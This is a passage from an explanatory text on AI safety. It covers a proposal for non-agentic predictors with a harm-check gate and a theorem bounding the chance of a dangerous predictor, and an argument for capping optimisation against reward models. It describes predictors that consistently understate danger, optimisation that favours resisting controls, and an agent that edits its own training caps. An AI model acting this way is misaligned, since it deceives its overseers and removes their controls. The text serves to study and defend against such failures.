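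1. **Preparing the data.** A program separates established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims. It records an ordinary text as "this source said X on this date", so the predictor has to explain why somebody said X, and need not accept or imitate it.
2. **Training.** The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a broad set of initial assumptions. Nothing in training depends on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by measuring their errors in real use.
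3. **Use.** Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of specified harms, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict accurately cannot improve its current training score by making the world more predictable, because the dataset is fixed. Later observations can enter only a new dataset for a later training run.

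They also consider the possibility that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause a harm that requires many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and consistently. Their main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If R is one in a thousand, the same C gives a bound of 100%, which provides no guarantee.

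Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because consistent deception needs many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their consequences. This argument is vulnerable because one simple mechanism, such as a learned tendency to understate danger whenever this serves some goal, could produce all the errors at once. Cohen and colleagues' earlier argument about imitators, which give simple behaviours more probability than complicated ones, suggests that such mechanisms may not be so rare. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors would still be rare among predictors with the same loss, whatever caused it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how often networks learn such mechanisms.

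The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that interact. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor towards harm. Because it defines danger by what the data imply, a hazard missing from the data may go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-preparation program must do but do not provide a finished one.

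The summariser's training doesn't meet the central condition, because it rewards summaries that readers are likely to approve of. Subtracting λu does not change that. The laboratory could instead use such a predictor to estimate how likely a summary is to omit a study's main limitation, and include that estimate in u. The predictor would have no training incentive to report low uncertainty. But the guarantee would not extend to the summariser, because Bengio and colleagues exclude larger agentic systems built around the predictor.

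### A limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. A written objective never fully captures what its developers intend, and training never satisfies the objective exactly. They hold that strong optimisation can turn even small gaps like these into a large failure, and that nobody can predict where this will begin. They also argue that controls which restrict a system's autonomy rule out some high-scoring courses of action, so continued optimisation favours resistance to those controls.

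A limit could cap the number of training steps, the KL divergence from the reference policy or the number of outputs in best-of-N. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, it does not depend on u being right for any particular output. But the right value is hard to choose. In the earlier toy model, the true reward peaks at a distance of 2 from the reference policy. A limit of 1 keeps three quarters of the possible gain, while a limit of 4 allows all of it to be lost. If nobody can locate the peak in advance, there is no way to be sure beforehand that a limit is low enough.

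Audits can help during training if experts can judge the outputs and the decline is gradual enough to notice. Maier and colleagues think the plausible default is the severe form of failure, in which the true reward can fall without bound. The evidence from reward models is less alarming, since Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two they tested. But a loss of control would leave no opportunity to audit and try again, so the argument for a low limit is stronger for systems that could cause such a loss than for a summariser.

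The limit must also cover every kind of search. A policy that stops training at a safe distance can still reach overrated outputs if someone later draws 10,000 summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one. The laboratory would also need to enforce the limit from outside the system, keeping its caps, like its reward models, where the agent cannot edit them, because a coding agent that can set λ to zero can probably also raise the number of training steps.
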